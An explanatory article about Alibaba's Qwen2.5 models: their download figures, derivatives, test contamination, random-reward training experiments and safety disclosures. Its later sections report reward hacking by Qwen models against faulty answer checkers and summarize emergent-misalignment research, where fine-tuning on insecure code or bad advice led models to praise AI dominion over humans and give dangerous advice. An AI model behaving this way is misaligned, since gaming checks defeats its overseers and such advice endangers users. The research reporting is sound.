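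Hugging Face published lower figures for its own site that month. It counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Hugging Face also found more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives, about half of Alibaba's number, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (2026). Alibaba may have included other platforms or used a looser definition. All of these counts cover every generation of Qwen, so they are weak evidence of how widely Qwen2.5 itself was used.

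*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives figures for the ten most downloaded models in each size class. Twelve of these models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and together they had about 693 million downloads by 23 May 2026. The table shows the leading Qwen2.5 model in each class.

| Size class | Leading Qwen2.5 model | Downloads | Rank | First in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 0.5B-Instruct | 42.9 million | 2 | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) |
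| 1B to 5B | 1.5B-Instruct | 175 million | 2 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) |
| 7B to 9B | 7B-Instruct | 133.8 million | 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) |
| 10B to 50B | 14B-Instruct | 37.6 million | 2 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) |
| 50B to 100B | 72B-Instruct | 6.7 million | 4 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) |

The family's popularity comes from its small models. The 72B-Instruct, which Alibaba had compared with Llama 3.1 405B, accounts for only about 1% of those 693 million downloads.

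Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and then serves millions of customers from its own machines adds only one download. Both effects raise the counts of small models relative to larger ones, because small models are quick to download and convenient for testing.

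Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to correct for automated downloads by counting at most one download per user per day and ignoring models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching models that nobody uses any more. For August 2024 to August 2025, which includes Qwen2.5's first 11 months, they put Qwen's share of all downloads at 4.6% and DeepSeek's at 9.6%. Lambert and Brand's totals instead rank Qwen above DeepSeek. Qwen had already reached 325 million downloads by September 2025, when it overtook Llama, while DeepSeek had 128 million in January 2026.

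Repeated downloads probably explain part of the difference. But Longpre and colleagues also credit repackaged copies to whoever uploaded them, which lowers Qwen's share in their ranking. One compressed copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct accounted for 0.9% of all downloads.

Lambert and Brand argue that other usage data show the same trends as downloads, which is true of the general shift from American to Chinese models but not of Qwen's lead. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the open-model tokens in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27.2%. OpenRouter reports only the ten most used open models each month, so these figures may miss a family whose use is spread over many sizes.

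Derivatives are better evidence of deliberate choice, because training a model takes some effort. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. They consider the release of Qwen2.5 a pivotal moment in that change.

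### Why developers chose Qwen2.5

Qwen2.5's range of sizes was a large part of its appeal. A developer could test an idea on the 0.5B model with a single consumer graphics card, then repeat the test on a larger model from the same family. Llama 3.1 came in only three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, although Meta later added smaller models. Qwen2.5's 14B and 32B models suited people who wanted a more capable model than an 8B but didn't have the hardware to run a 70B.

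Qwen2.5 models were also easier to access than Llama models. Most carry the Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone can download them without requesting permission. Llama's users first have to accept Meta's conditions, and Longpre and colleagues list Llama models among those with restricted access.

The small models were also good for their size, especially at mathematics and code, and most people download small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters.

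Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave similar reasons for using Qwen in production, saying it was faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models, according to a post by Nathan Lambert reproduced by the software company Red Hat (2026). Lambert does not say which version Airbnb used, so it may not have been Qwen2.5.

### DeepSeek's distilled models and s1

The best-known derivatives of Qwen2.5 come from DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, which is too large for most people to run. It also released six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1, a process called distillation. DeepSeek built four of these from Qwen2.5, using the mathematics models for the 1.5B and 7B versions and the general base models for the 14B and 32B versions. It built the other two from Llama.

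DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them without using reinforcement learning. The distilled 7B scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, whereas Alibaba's own instruction-tuned math model of that size had solved five of the 30 problems. The distilled 32B scored 72.6%, above the 63.6% that DeepSeek reported for OpenAI's o1-mini.

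DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32B base model, for more than 10,000 steps, and got 47.0%. At this size, imitating a stronger model worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. By May 2026, people had downloaded the distilled 32B model 24.7 million times, slightly more than Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, according to Lambert and Brand.

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues, in a group led from Stanford, showed that far fewer examples could be enough. They selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions and paired them with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. To make the model reason for longer, their software added the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake.

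| Model | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 84.0% |
| s1, without added waiting | 15 | 92.6% |
| s1, with added waiting | 17 | 93.0% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, since the waiting raised the AIME score by only two problems. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics. They probably taught it to make better use of what it had already learned from Alibaba's training data, so the same method might do less for a model with a weaker grounding in mathematics.

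### Use since the release of newer Qwen models

Alibaba replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 in April 2025 and released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba has not released its weights. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen2.5-Max, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the decision as a break with earlier flagships.

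On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released a smaller open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as intended for coding and for use on people's own machines. The model combines multimodal input and long context, which Alibaba had split between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-1M. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model lists the Apache 2.0 licence.

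Developers of a new product now have little reason to start with Qwen2.5, unless they need a very small model that already works well for the task. They have more reason to keep it in existing software, because replacing a model means testing everything again. In May 2026, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had more than twice as many total downloads as Qwen3-8B, but it had been available for seven months longer, and cumulative totals don't measure how many people were still using it.

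Researchers have a stronger reason to stay with the older models, because new experiments on them are easy to compare with earlier work, including the many reinforcement learning studies that used the family.

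## Outside tests of the mathematics scores and experiments on safety, 2025 to 2026

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many researchers took up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Few groups could afford to repeat this on a model of DeepSeek's size, and many used Qwen2.5 instead. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) cites four early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with Qwen2.5 models.

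This reliance on one model family was risky. If a training method worked only because of something peculiar to Qwen2.5, every paper that tested it on Qwen2.5 would report success, and the method would seem to work in general.

### How Alibaba filtered out test questions

One possible peculiarity is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba filtered it out. The team compared each training text with each test question and found the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It removed the training text if that sequence had at least 13 tokens and made up at least 60% of the shorter text. The mathematics team used a similar rule, and the Coder team removed texts that shared ten consecutive words with a test.

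Such rules catch copies and near copies but miss rewording. One MATH test question asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + ⋯ + 9 + 10 is divided by 9. A web page might reword it like this: "Add the whole numbers from one to ten, then take away nine as many times as you can. How much is left?" The answer is still 1, but only a couple of words appear in the same order as in the test question, so this version would pass. A Chinese translation of a word problem would probably pass too. An exact copy of any test question shorter than 13 tokens would also pass, because it cannot share 13 tokens with anything.

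Alibaba did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot search it for test questions and have had to infer its contents from how the models behave.

### Training with random and wrong rewards

The first strong sign that Qwen2.5 was unusual came in June 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the method Alibaba had used, but replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, before this training. The table shows its scores after 300 training steps.

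| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer placed in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Rewards decided by a coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they contained no information about mathematics. Rewarding wrong answers produced a larger gain than the coin toss. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to the right one, so the reward still favored mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to finish its solution and state an answer clearly to earn a reward.

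Llama 3 models and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, barely improved with the same random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen2.5 but often failed on the other models. The paper cites ten recent studies that drew conclusions from experiments centered on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Those conclusions may still be right, but success on Qwen2.5 alone is weak evidence for them.

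Shao and colleagues found one likely cause in the model's use of code. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. Training raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more, even when the rewards were random. On average across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model had switched from words to code.

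A simple test supports this explanation. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also hurt the general Qwen2.5-7B, which already wrote code in 92% of its answers but did better without code. Reasoning in code therefore helps the mathematics models, but not the whole Qwen2.5 family.

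However, code cannot fully explain the gains. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer improved scores, as expected, but rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500.

The gains were also much smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME contest, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 contest, held after Alibaba released the models, the substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This suggests that familiarity with the older problems contributed to the gains.

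### Completing test questions from memory

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for that familiarity directly by giving the models only the beginning of a test question and checking whether they could complete it. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in MATH-500, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question, about divisors.

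The table shows how often each base model reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

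These results are hard to explain unless the models saw many of the questions in training. If they were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, they would also have completed some of the 2025 questions. Alibaba named MATH as one of two example tests when describing the filter for its mathematics corpus, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced more of MATH-500 than of any other test. The contamination was uneven, though. The models could complete almost none of Minerva Math, even though it dates from 2022.

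Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, but it may have recalled the full question and then solved it, without having memorized the solution. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is hard to do by reciting answers. The table therefore doesn't show how many points contamination added to Alibaba's published scores. The possible effect is largest on small tests. The base model could complete the text of six of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version had solved only five.

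Wu and colleagues then tested whether random rewards would work on problems that no model could have seen. They generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, with up to 20 steps each. Exact matches would have been rare because many answers were long decimals, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the reward was

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

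Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, the reward is about 0.75.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH-500.

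That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Besides being new, the long arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in needing precise calculation, with which code helps little unless it is run, and the model's initial confidence in its answers is much lower. A fairer comparison would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH. The AIME 2025 results come closer to this and also show small gains, but that contest has only 30 problems.

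### Low starting scores and the effect of clipping

Low starting scores may also make the improvement look larger than it is. Researchers often give a model questions in a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. A base model has not learned to answer in that format. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that Qwen2.5 base models reasoned better without a template, and Wu and colleagues saw scores drop sharply when they added the official template. By their account, much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach without the template.

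*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to Shao and colleagues' work, reports that even an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%, almost as much as random rewards did. With correct rewards the model reached 78.5%, still below the 83.6% that Alibaba had reported for its own instruction-tuned version on the full MATH test. Methods that produce a large gain in the base model may therefore be easy ways to recover part of what ordinary post-training already provides.

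To explain how random rewards can improve a model, Shao and colleagues put the main emphasis on GRPO's clipping in the February 2026 version of their paper. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often. But with clipping set at 20%, upward pushes stop counting once the probability is 20% above its earlier value, and downward pushes stop counting once it is 20% below. The two limits balance for a token with a probability of 0.5, but for a token at 0.85 the upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies. On average, this raises the token's probability, and the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write.

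Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it strengthens memorized answers, while Shao and colleagues emphasize the coding habit. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can have both memorized answers and a coding habit.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes declined with it on, nearly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had found. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio does not rule clipping out, because with random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero over time, while a small consistent bias adds up. The conflicting runs are a bigger problem for the clipping theory. Shao and colleagues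 had noted that results without clipping varied widely by chance.

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong relative to the problems. Suppose a model writes $G$ answers to a question and $n_c$ of them are correct. Correct rewards would give the correct answers a combined advantage, before GRPO's final scaling, of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

On average, random rewards remove the total advantage that correct answers would get under accurate rewards. With 16 answers, that loss is 4 when eight are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss may explain why training is steadier for strong models. It does not explain why they improve, because the correct answers' average advantage under random rewards is zero however strong the model is.

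Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the formula. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though training without clipping later collapsed. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen2.5, but they acknowledge that this model's base and teacher models also show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The starting score was again low, since DeepSeek had reported 89.1% for the same distilled model. Some of the gain could have come from finishing more answers within the 8,192-token limit.

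*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* reports a controlled experiment comparing models that saw test items in pre-training with models that did not. The contaminated models' advantage could fade almost to zero after another 25 billion tokens of ordinary training, but later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data brought it back. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, whereas reinforcement learning also improved results on similar tests that had not leaked. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a contaminated model's real skill while also recovering memorized material.

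Two papers from October 2026 leave the cause unsettled. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used random rewards and replaced the questions with sequences of random tokens. Adding the instruction "Solve the math problem" sharply changed the outcome for OLMo-2, and the pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the view that a prompt can draw out general habits even when there is no question to remember. *Checking the Checkers* compares contamination, clipping and model strength as explanations and calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

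A gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 is poor evidence that a training method works, whichever explanation is right. A convincing test needs problems newer than the model, at least one other model family, and a comparison with training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3.

### What Alibaba disclosed about safety

Alibaba published far less about safety than about mathematics. It used six criteria to label answers for the general models' reward model, two of which were harmlessness and freedom from bias. Harmlessness covers content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behavior, and freedom from bias covers gender, race, nationality and politics, among other things.

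The Qwen Team tested that reward model on the safety part of Reward Bench, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 92.7, while the best of the three competing models scored 95.1. The evaluation section has no safety test of the language models that Alibaba released. Its "Alignment Tasks" measure how well a model follows instructions and how much a judge likes its answers, but not whether it refuses dangerous requests. The reward model's score cannot replace a safety test of the language models, because the team found that such scores do not predict how good the resulting language model will be.

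This was a step back from the previous generation. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) had tested the 72B model with requests involving illegal acts, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy. The model gave harmful answers about as often as GPT-4 and less often than Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral.

One weakness related to the mathematics experiments is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the program that checks its answers instead of solving the task. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A model that learns readily from almost any reward may also learn readily from a faulty one.

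### Emergent misalignment

Qwen2.5 also became a standard subject for research on how a model's behavior can go wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. The examples contained no other bad behavior, but the fine-tuned models sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over people or gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. The term "emergent misalignment" refers to broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

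The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, compared with none before the training. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o. Models did not develop the problem when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to depend on the assistant deceiving someone who had asked for ordinary help.

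The Qwen result was hard to study because the 32B Coder model trained on insecure code seldom gave misaligned answers and was often incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that about 6% of its answers were misaligned and only 67% were coherent. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Qwen2.5 models trained on these texts gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in the 0.5B model, and also in Llama and Google's Gemma models, so it is much better established as a general result than the gains from random rewards.

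The researchers also found that a tiny change to the model was enough. A layer in a language model multiplies its input $x$ by a large table of numbers, $W$. They left $W$ alone and trained only two short lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that the output became

$$Wx+(a^\top x)\,b$$

The added part always points in the same direction, $b$, and the input determines only its size and sign. Changing a single layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in this way was enough to make the model broadly misaligned.

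In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They took a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that harmful training had made misaligned, and compared its average internal activations during misaligned and aligned answers. The difference gave them a direction associated with misalignment, and removing it greatly reduced the behavior, even in versions of the model trained on different bad advice.

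This work depended on open weights. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o but not read or edit its internal values, so outsiders can observe the harmful behavior but not trace it. With Qwen2.5, any laboratory can repeat the training, inspect the result and try a remedy, and the small sizes make this affordable. Anyone can also train and share a harmful version, and Alibaba cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.
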